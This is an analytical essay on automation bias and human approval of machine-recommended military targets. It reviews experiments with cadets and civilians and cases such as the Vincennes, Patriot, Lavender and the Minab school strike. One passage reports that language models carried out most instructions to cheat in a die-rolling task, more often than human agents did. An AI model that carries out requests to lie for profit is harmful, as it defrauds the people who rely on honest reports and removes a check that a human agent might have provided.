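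Participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (32 out of 60) than they gave as free agents (29). Acting through someone else may have made it a little easier to harm someone. But an order also earned money for the agent who carried it out, so some commanders may have ordered shocks to help the agent.

These participants were civilians, and soldiers may respond differently. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, found that junior officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilian students even when they chose freely. Senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency than privates. The study compared different people rather than following the same ones through training, so it could not establish that training caused the difference. The evidence counts against the alternative that cadets with a weak sense of agency drop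 out before they become seniors, because the junior cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

### Cadets deciding whether to attack

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) studied machine advice in a simulated military decision. Thirty-one cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators looking at a grid of friendly troops. When an enemy appeared, five allies would die if the cadet held fire. Attacking would kill the enemy, but in the difficult cases it also had a 10% to 50% chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies.

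If *n* is the number of allies at risk and *p* the probability that an attack kills them, attacking leads to fewer expected allied deaths when

*np* < 5

With 20 allies at 10% risk, the expected loss from attacking is two, so attacking is better by this standard. At 30% risk, the expected loss is six, so holding fire is better.

The cadets worked with three kinds of help:

| Help from the system | Felt responsibility (−100 to 100) | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
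|---|---|---|
| Basic display of distances | 84 | 94.1% |
| Display plus a scale showing the risk | 72 | 92.6% |
| Display plus a yes-or-no recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

The cadets felt 25 points less responsible with a recommendation than with the basic display, but their decisions were no worse. The kind of help did not significantly change how often they attacked, or their estimates of the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone. Here too, the direct and indirect measures gave different results. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the two may depend on different mental processes.

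Good advice could not have changed the number of attacks much. Under the formula, attacking is the better choice in seven of the 15 difficult combinations, the worse choice in seven and neither in one. The cadets attacked in 54% of the difficult cases, so they were already close to the rate the formula implies.

The recommendations always followed the formula, so the cadets never had to resist a bad one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that advice can lower felt responsibility, but it didn't test commission errors. Faas and colleagues cite a later paper from Salatino's group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), as showing that an AI's behaviour heavily influences people's decisions in morally difficult situations. If people feel less responsible and are also easily swayed, the quality of the advice is especially important.

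### Cheating through a machine

The largest changes in behaviour come from research on dishonesty. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls. Participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, gave almost the same results:

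| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Giving a machine an exact rule for each number | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who cheats by writing a rule has to tell the machine to report a six after a roll of two, but turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the lie unstated and avoid seeing themselves as a liar.

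This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiments do not establish it. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. The dial may have encouraged cheating in another way, by presenting profit as a legitimate goal. Rewording its labels did not change the result, but the new labels still mentioned profit.

Delegating a task is also different from approving a recommendation. A person who sets a dial doesn't see exactly what the machine will do, whereas a reviewer sees a specific target before accepting it. The reviewer is in this way closer to the people who wrote exact rules, among whom honesty fell least. Setting the dial is more like a decision made earlier and higher up, such as a commander's instruction that the software produce more targets, which the commander can give without picturing any of the people it adds to the list.

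In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. In the die task, they requested cheating from both at about the same rate. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although they were paid to comply, while the language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% to 95%. Replacing a subordinate with software can therefore remove someone who might have refused, whether or not the person in charge feels less responsible.

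### Distress among drone crews

The distress among drone operators that Schwarz noted also bears on whether they feel responsible. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, describes crews who work 12-hour shifts for weeks, watch people for long periods and then go over the footage of their strikes. Some suffer moral injury, meaning guilt, shame and turmoil after violating deeply held ethical beliefs. Israeli operators also see dead bodies on their screens, sometimes several times during their service, according to *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*.

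The evidence on post-traumatic stress disorder is more mixed. Xue and colleagues write that drone operators have it about as often as some combat troops, or more often. Yet they give a rate of 8.2% within two years for US Army drone operators, below the 10% to 18% they give for deployed combat troops. Distance may protect operators from some kinds of trauma. The lower figure could also reflect stigma, or a definition of the disorder that emphasises direct exposure to danger.

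Guilt is more relevant to responsibility than general trauma is. According to the review, crews who carry out strikes report more guilt, shame and brooding than crews who only do surveillance. Both groups watch people through a screen from far away, so taking part in the killing probably explains some of the difference. Strike crews evidently feel responsible despite the distance, at least afterwards.

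An analyst who sees only a file and a score contributes to the decision to kill, as a strike crew does, but doesn't spend hours watching the person or see the body afterwards. The analyst may feel much less than the crews if it takes prolonged watching to keep a distant person real, but nearly as much if knowing that one helped to kill someone is enough. Nobody seems to have measured guilt or felt responsibility in such analysts, so we can't assume from the crews' distress that the analysts feel it too. But Maven's users, who also review machine nominations, can watch the strikes they order.

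### Does feeling less responsible lead to wrong approvals?

These experiments support shared responsibility more than the other two effects that Cummings combined in the moral buffer. People felt less responsible when a machine advised them, shared their decision or left them a single option. But a human partner had much the same effect as a computer, and people were often partly right to feel this way because they had less control.

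Some evidence, mainly from research on obedience and remote harm, also suggests that distance makes people feel less responsible, but drone crews can feel guilty even though they act through a screen. The evidence that people defer to machines is the strongest of the three, because participants in the simulator experiments repeatedly followed wrong recommendations. However, people can defer to a machine without feeling less accountable.

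No experiment seems to have shown that feeling less responsible causes people to approve more wrong recommendations. The drone overseers and the Belgian cadets felt less responsible, but neither group had to choose between sound evidence and bad advice. Köbis and colleagues changed people's behaviour a great deal but did not show that a change in felt responsibility was the reason. Pilots who felt more accountable checked their automation more, but that correlation cannot show which came first.

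Even if an experiment found that automated recommendations made reviewers feel less responsible and make more errors, it would not show that one effect caused the other. A recommendation could reduce reviewers' sense of responsibility and, separately, let them skip looking at the evidence. In that case, an interface that restored their sense of responsibility would make them feel worse about their mistakes without helping them catch more of them.

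## Do the same errors appear in experiments on military decisions?

People follow wrong advice in simulated military tasks too, but the rate varies widely. In one experiment, cadets switched to a wrong answer about 8% of the time when an AI gave bad advice. In another, civilians gave up about half of their correct answers when a robot disagreed. The cadets could check the advice against a picture in front of them, while the civilians had to rely on memory.

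### Matching weapons to targets

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), people matched friendly units to enemy targets under time pressure. Reliable advice helped them decide faster, but wrong advice made their choices less accurate.

Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a choice and was usually right. Machine nominations are also recommendations, and any army that uses them hopes they will usually be right.

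Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a display for the Tactical Tomahawk, the missile that prompted Cummings's moral buffer argument. When a new target appears, an operator must choose which missile in flight to redirect. Sixty-four engineering students solved two such problems on paper, using a grid that showed which missiles could reach the target and how much time was left to decide. For one problem, the grid also ranked the three candidate missiles by how well they suited the target.

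For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account. Cummings and Guerlain give the example of a prediction that another target will soon appear.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. They made more errors when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. This suggests automation bias but does not establish it, because students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of information to weigh, which may have made their problem harder whatever the computer recommended. Comparing them with unaided students given the same information would have separated the two explanations.

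The designers dropped the ranking from the next prototype. The computer would still search for missiles that could reach the target, but the operator would choose among them without a recommendation. This division of work is sensible when the search depends on facts such as remaining fuel. It would be riskier if software filtered the possible targets before a commander saw them. War on the Rocks distinguishes classic automation bias, in which people see the alternatives but discount them, from AI-enabled work that narrows the options before the commander knows there is a choice. Removing the recommendation from the screen would not solve the second problem.

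### Deciding whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image showed whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

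The robot disagreed at random in half of the rounds.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

By these figures, participants in the first experiment abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. They therefore had some sense of when they were right, but not enough to resist bad advice reliably. The 41.3% accuracy in the second experiment seems too low. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to switch when they had been right, which should have kept accuracy at about 45% or higher.

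Many of these reversals were not strictly commission errors, because the symbol had disappeared and participants could not check it. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident in them initially. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were, so deferring to it was reasonable given what they believed.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they could not easily tell that its opinions were worthless. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an independent partner who is right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about six. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they had little else to judge the robot by.

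In the first experiment, whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen made no significant difference. In the second, humanlike speech made only a small difference. Participants who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. This suggests they deferred mainly because they thought it was competent, rather than for the reason Cummings proposed, that they saw it as an authority.

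Participants were also less likely to change their minds when they had first identified civilians. The possibility of killing innocent people seems to have made them more cautious, although they still often followed the robot. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real target identification, and its results can't be used to estimate how often trained analysts would make errors.

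### Cadets and military personnel

In a May 2025 survey experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

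When the AI gave wrong advice about an image that participants could check, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are apparently lower because they cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

Cadets followed wrong advice far less often than the students in Skitka's joystick experiment, who followed 65% of wrong directives. The cadets had to commit to an answer first, had no competing task and could compare the aircraft with a guide. Cadets whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer, so the rate of switching among those who started out right must be somewhat higher than 8.3%.

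Military training may explain part of the difference between cadets and the public, but the experiment can't show that it does. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this, but the groups also took part three years apart, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way.

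The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials (229 of 516), but this figure probably exaggerates their aversion to algorithms. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, cadets would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. People who were right 77% of the time in practice would seldom have disagreed with correct advice. The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed.

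A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI system that supports real targeting decisions. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's advice reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

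This is the best evidence against assuming that military reviewers approve whatever a machine proposes. It does not show that they can tell good nominations from bad ones, because a general reluctance to approve would also reduce commission errors. Explanations that make people more willing to accept advice could increase these errors, unless the explanations also help people notice what is wrong with the advice. An experiment also can't easily reproduce a long shift, or months of working with a system that has usually been right.

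### How approving a target differs from flying

Some features of target approval should make commission errors more likely than in the cockpit experiments, while others could work in either direction.

| Condition | Cockpit experiments | Target approval | Expected effect on commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy gauge | Other instruments were accurate and available | Evidence is often incomplete or from the same source | More likely when contrary evidence is weak |
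| Time needed to check | Usually seconds | Seconds to days | More likely when checking is slow or rushed |
| Machine's error rate | Low and set by the experimenter | Varies and may be unknown | A higher rate makes each wrong nomination less likely to pass, but there are more of them |
| Learning the outcome | A real pilot often finds out soon | A reviewer may never find out | More likely |
| Who bears the cost | A real pilot is on board | Mostly people elsewhere | Unclear |
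| Deception | None by an enemy | Enemies hide and mislead sensors | More likely, unless reviewers expect it |

Without a trustworthy gauge, a reviewer can more easily explain away ambiguous evidence against a nomination. If the reviewer has no evidence against it, a wrong approval doesn't count as a commission error, so counting only commission errors could make a system look safer just because its users have less information.

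The time available to check a recommendation depends on the kind of operation. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff explain in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that staff usually plan deliberate strikes 24 to 96 hours ahead, which can leave more time for checking than a pilot has in an emergency. Staff have much less time when targets appear during an operation. Software that scans satellite images could produce thousands of detections, which would wait in a queue for analysts. In an extreme case that Cummings describes, operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

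Lowrance and colleagues propose letting some detections skip the analysts' queue when the software's confidence is high and the commander accepts the risk. A person would still have to authorise every strike. Skipping the queue would save analysts' time for doubtful cases, but a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, especially for images unlike those in its training data. If a detection skips the queue, the person who authorises the strike may be the first to examine that detection.

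People become less careful with an aid that is always accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. But a less accurate aid gives people more wrong advice to follow, so the number of commission errors depends on both effects. In Shah and Bliss's combat identification task, students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless they were accountable.

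Feedback could help reviewers adjust their trust. In the Berlin life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid make a mistake were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. But a reviewer may learn that a missile hit the right building without learning whether the right person was inside. If nobody investigates, a wrong approval can look like a success and make the reviewer more confident in the machine.

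Unlike a pilot, a reviewer can approve a wrong strike without risking their own life. If personal risk makes people check more carefully, reviewers will check less carefully than pilots. But the Israeli personnel were most sceptical of AI when collateral damage would be high, so concern for others may partly replace fear for oneself. Reviewers may also fear what will happen to their own side if they reject a real threat.

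The flight experiments had no equivalent of enemy deception. An enemy can look for errors the software makes and trigger them repeatedly. Hiding a vehicle mainly causes the software to miss it, whereas a decoy can cause a wrong nomination. If the decoy also fools the reviewer's other sources, checking those sources won't help. Reviewers who know the enemy uses decoys could also become more suspicious of genuine targets.

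### When an imperfect aid still reduces harm

People who work without AI also make mistakes. Lowrance and colleagues point out that combat puts analysts under heavy pressure, and that software can search continuously without getting tired. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that a 20-person team using the Maven system did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. If a military kept even a few dozen of the people no longer needed for that work to check nominations, reviewers could spend much more time on each one.

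An example with 1,000 nominations shows how software can reduce mistaken strikes even if reviewers often follow its errors. All the figures are invented, and the comparison makes these assumptions:

- Human analysts or software can produce the 1,000 nominations. Analysts get 12% of theirs wrong, and the software gets 5% wrong.
- Reviewers approve 40% of the analysts' wrong nominations and 60% of the software's, because they trust the software more. The second figure is close to the 65% from the joystick experiment.
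- Reviewers reject 10% of right nominations from either source.
- Every approval leads to a strike, and every wrong strike does the same amount of harm.
- Reviewers do not change their behaviour when the error rate or the number of nominations changes.

| | Nominated by analysts | Nominated by software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 120 | 50 |
| Wrong strikes | 48 | 30 |
| Right strikes | 792 | 855 |

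The software leads to 63 more correct strikes and 18 fewer wrong ones, even though reviewers are 50% more likely to approve each of its mistakes. Someone who looked only at the reviewers' commission error rate would conclude that the software had made things worse.

The number of wrong strikes is *Npc*, where *N* is the number of nominations, *p* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers approve. To find when the software loses its advantage, one can change a single assumption at a time and compare the result with the analysts' 48 wrong strikes:

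| Assumption changed | Software does more harm through wrong strikes if |
|---|---|
| Share of its nominations that are wrong | It exceeds 8% |
| Share of its wrong nominations that reviewers approve | It exceeds 96% |
| Number of its nominations | It exceeds 1,600 |
| Average harm from its wrong strikes | It exceeds 1.6 times that of the analysts' |

With a 5% error rate, the software would outperform the analysts even if reviewing were very poor. But that rate may not hold when conditions change. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer that must recognise partly hidden ones in winter. Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time in familiar conditions and 20% of the time in unfamiliar ones, while the analysts' error rate stays the same. The software's advantage disappears once a fifth of its nominations come from unfamiliar conditions,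 because its average error rate is then 8%.

Making the software more accurate won't necessarily help if reviewers respond by checking less. If 8% of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers approve 60% of the wrong ones, there are 48 wrong strikes. If the error rate falls to 6% but reviewers approve 85% of the wrong ones, there are 51. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also finds that a more capable AI can make a human-AI team less accurate, depending partly on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and partly on how the person combines the two.

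The limit of 1,600 nominations may be the easiest to exceed, because militaries want this software largely for its speed. If it produces 2,000 nominations in the time analysts need for 1,000, right strikes rise from 792 to 1,710 and wrong strikes rise from 48 to 60. More people could then die by mistake, even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake. The extra right strikes might save more lives than the extra wrong strikes take, if they stop attacks that would otherwise have happened. They might also hit targets that nobody would have considered worth striking when each nomination took more work.

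## What do known cases of military approval show?

Militaries rarely publish how often their reviewers approve wrong recommendations, so the public record consists mostly of cases that ended in disaster or nearly did. Few of the best-known cases are clearly commission errors.

| Case | What the machine put forward | Time to decide | Commission error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Correct data on a climbing airliner | Under 4 minutes | No, the crew misread the data |
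| British Tornado, 2003 | An aircraft labelled as a missile | About 1 minute | Doubtful, the crew had little evidence against the label |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A false missile track | Unclear | Doubtful, perhaps nobody ordered the launch |
| Lavender in Gaza, from 2023 | People marked as suspected militants | Reportedly about 20 seconds | Probably in some cases, but the evidence on each is missing |
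| Chinese ship, 2026 | A false claim about cargo | Unknown | No, officials stopped the operation |
| Minab school, 2026 | Reportedly, the site as a target | Unknown | Probably, if press accounts are right |

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and controlled its missiles. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members identified it as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, according to the Navy's investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

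Fogarty's team compared the crew's reports with the Aegis recordings, which showed the airliner climbing steadily along its assigned route and transmitting a civilian code. The team concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

The machine's data were right, so the crew's mistake was not a commission error. The recorded altitude would have given them a strong reason to hold fire if they had relied on it more. Their mistake was more like that of the Berlin students who opened the right reading but remembered the wrong value.

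The equipment still made the mistake easier. The large screen in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so he depended on others to read the altitude from smaller displays and call it out. The operator who reported a military identification code had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it could pick up a different aircraft. Fisher and Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters*, report that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant military aircraft. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received accurate information about the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

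### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system destroyed two coalition aircraft. In March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew of two. In April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The British inquiry found that Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the Tornado an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because its identification equipment had lost power.

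This crew did check, and the result seemed to confirm the machine's output. Better evidence existed elsewhere, but the crew couldn't see the wider picture of friendly flights because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. If "available" evidence means evidence the crew could get, this was hardly a commission error, and most of the fault lies with whoever sent the battery into action without that equipment.

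The case for the label is that the crew could have waited. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also criticised training that taught crews to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. But the crew believed that waiting would risk a missile strike on their own position.

The loss of the F/A-18 may not have involved an approval. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the system produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, nobody ordered the launch, and the important decision was the earlier one to leave the system in automatic mode.

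The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 review that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits defence against a barrage of missiles, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With numbers like these, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If every sortie had come within Patriot's range and the software had mistaken one in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real attacks. Many sorties were never in range, so the true figure would differ. But a crew told only that the software was more than 99.9% accurate would have had a poor idea of how much to trust an alarm.

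Kahn and colleagues at CSET compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its routines. They say the Army relied on Patriot's automatic operation, while the Navy trained crews to understand Aegis and control how much it did automatically. The comparison is useful because the two systems do similar work, but it is limited because a battery defending against ballistic missiles often has less time than a ship's captain, and because the Navy's approach has also had failures. The Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and in December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

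### Lavender

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly marked people in Gaza whom the army could strike later, often at home, whereas air defence crews decide about an object that may be about to hit them. The main account is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the software scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

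According to the officers, the army approved wide use of these lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were right. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the army did not strike everyone listed. The true error rate could be higher, because the officers also described loose definitions of who counted as a Hamas operative.

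One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a female target indicated an error. The check could not detect a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone, and the officers mentioned both kinds of mistake. They also said nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence behind a nomination.

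In some cases, that intelligence may have contradicted Lavender, and approving a strike anyway would have been a commission error. The published testimony does not include the files, so outsiders can't say how often this happened. The testimony does describe automation bias, because the officers used the machine's output in place of the evidence. But they said they had permission to treat that output almost like an order. If so, the habit reflected army policy more than the weakness of tired analysts, and those who set the policy are accountable for it.

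#### What the officers said about responsibility

The officer who described the 20-second checks said he had "zero added-value as a human" apart from providing a stamp of approval. In terms of Douer and Meyer's formula, he thought his share in the decisions was close to zero, and he may well have been right, given how little he checked.

Another officer comes closer to describing a moral buffer: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The same officer said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier grieving for a friend. Part of what made it easier may therefore have been deference, a belief that the machine was fairer than people, rather than a feeling that the deaths were someone else's doing. Neither remark shows that an officer who felt more responsible would have caught more mistakes in 20 seconds.

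#### The army's denial

The IDF denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal and military criteria.

The two accounts conflict on what the software did. They conflict less on the checks, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Records of what analysts opened, and for how long, would do much to settle this, but the army has not published any.

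### The Chinese ship

Two further cases come from the war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the first for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They wrote that in spring 2026 US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim about the cargo came from an AI chatbot and was wrong.

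Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026).

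Officials looked more closely at the report "only just before the planned operation", according to the passages of CNN's article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. The officials discovered that AI had generated the report and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the military called off the operation. CNN does not name the officials or say what made them look again.

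The chatbot made a claim about cargo but did not propose a boarding, so strictly speaking it gave no automated recommendation. The people who read the report proposed the action. The analyst's part looks more like automation bias, though it is unclear from the accounts what, if anything, the analyst did to check the answer.

The commanders, by contrast, were reading a report in the usual format and apparently didn't know that a machine had written it. Someone who has learned to be sceptical of AI can't apply that scepticism to what looks like a colleague's work. Every later approval would also have rested on the same false claim, which is one way several reviewers can fail together.

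Every account depends on CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the preparations to board. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made something up, but the chatbot could instead have misread a real document. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not comment and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions.

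The case shows that people can catch an AI error late in a military operation, but it gives less assurance that they do so reliably. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no common guidelines for catching them.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission put the total at 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

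The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late October, and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The public account of the inquiry comes mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in it and reported that the Maven targeting system had recommended the site as a target.

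There was evidence against that recommendation. US intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reporting.

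The 2019 record counts as available only if the reviewers could open that system, which is not clear from the published accounts. The satellite pictures are a stronger reason to call the strike a commission error. They were commercially available, and a reviewer who had looked at one would have had good reason to stop. The term applies if Maven recommended the site and reviewers approved it without consulting a recent picture.

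The case may also have involved an omission error. Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. A reviewer who expected this would take the lack of a warning to mean that the data were current. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Each side could therefore assume that the other was checking how old the information was, much as crew members check less when they believe a colleague is checking.

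The findings summarised in Erfan's article include flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI, although the headline blames AI. The military had also cut back the office that works to protect civilians. People using the same database without AI could have chosen the same building. To show that Maven changed the outcome, investigators would have to establish what reviewers would have checked without it.

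It's also unclear who approved the strike and how long they spent on it. In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, gave his opinion that a human had made the final decision. Even if he's right, we can't infer much about the quality of the decision, because a commission error always involves a human decision. A school does not move, so any hurry probably came from the number of targets and the timing of the campaign.

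Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compares each target with recent pictures could have caught this mistake, but one that searches only the main database would have found the same outdated entry and seemed to confirm the target.

### Official assurances and the September hearing

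US officials answer concerns about such cases by pointing to human approval, as Admiral Cooper did in March 2026, the month after the Minab strike. His assurance that people make the decisions does not address the reported failures, which concern what those people checked.

The Pentagon's rules require more than a final human decision. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive mainly governs weapons that select or engage targets, so it is unclear how far it applies to software that nominates targets for people to strike with ordinary missiles. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI also make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment. But CNN found no single standard across the military for verifying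 information that AI produces. A duty to use judgment is hard to enforce without a standard for what reviewers must check.

On 16 September, two days before CNN's report on the ship, the House of Representatives' human rights commission held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio reported that critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The notice for Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. The hearing is therefore good evidence of what informed critics fear, but no witness represented the people who run the approval process.

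Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, doesn't oppose the technology but argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should redesign that oversight rather than abandon it. Part of what could be lost is the separation in British doctrine between a legal adviser, who considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser, who considers whether they should. The policy adviser has no fixed rule to apply, since a lawful strike can still divide an alliance or turn a local community against the forces that depend on it.

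Summers also contrasts targeting software with older automated air defences, which can complete an attack without a person but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. The Patriot cases show that such limits can be badly chosen. But because the limits were written down, the British inquiry could examine the criteria for labelling an aircraft as a missile and say that they were too broad. Investigators may find it much harder to examine why a system that combines many kinds of intelligence ranked one building above another.

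### Why these cases can't give an error rate

When a reviewer correctly rejects a nominated target, no strike follows and the decision usually goes unreported. In 1988 the commander of the frigate Sides tracked the airliner that the nearby Vincennes shot down, and judged that it was not a threat. His judgment became widely known only because the Vincennes crew attacked. The Chinese ship is a rare case in which an error caught late became public without a related mistaken attack, and anonymous sources disclosed it.

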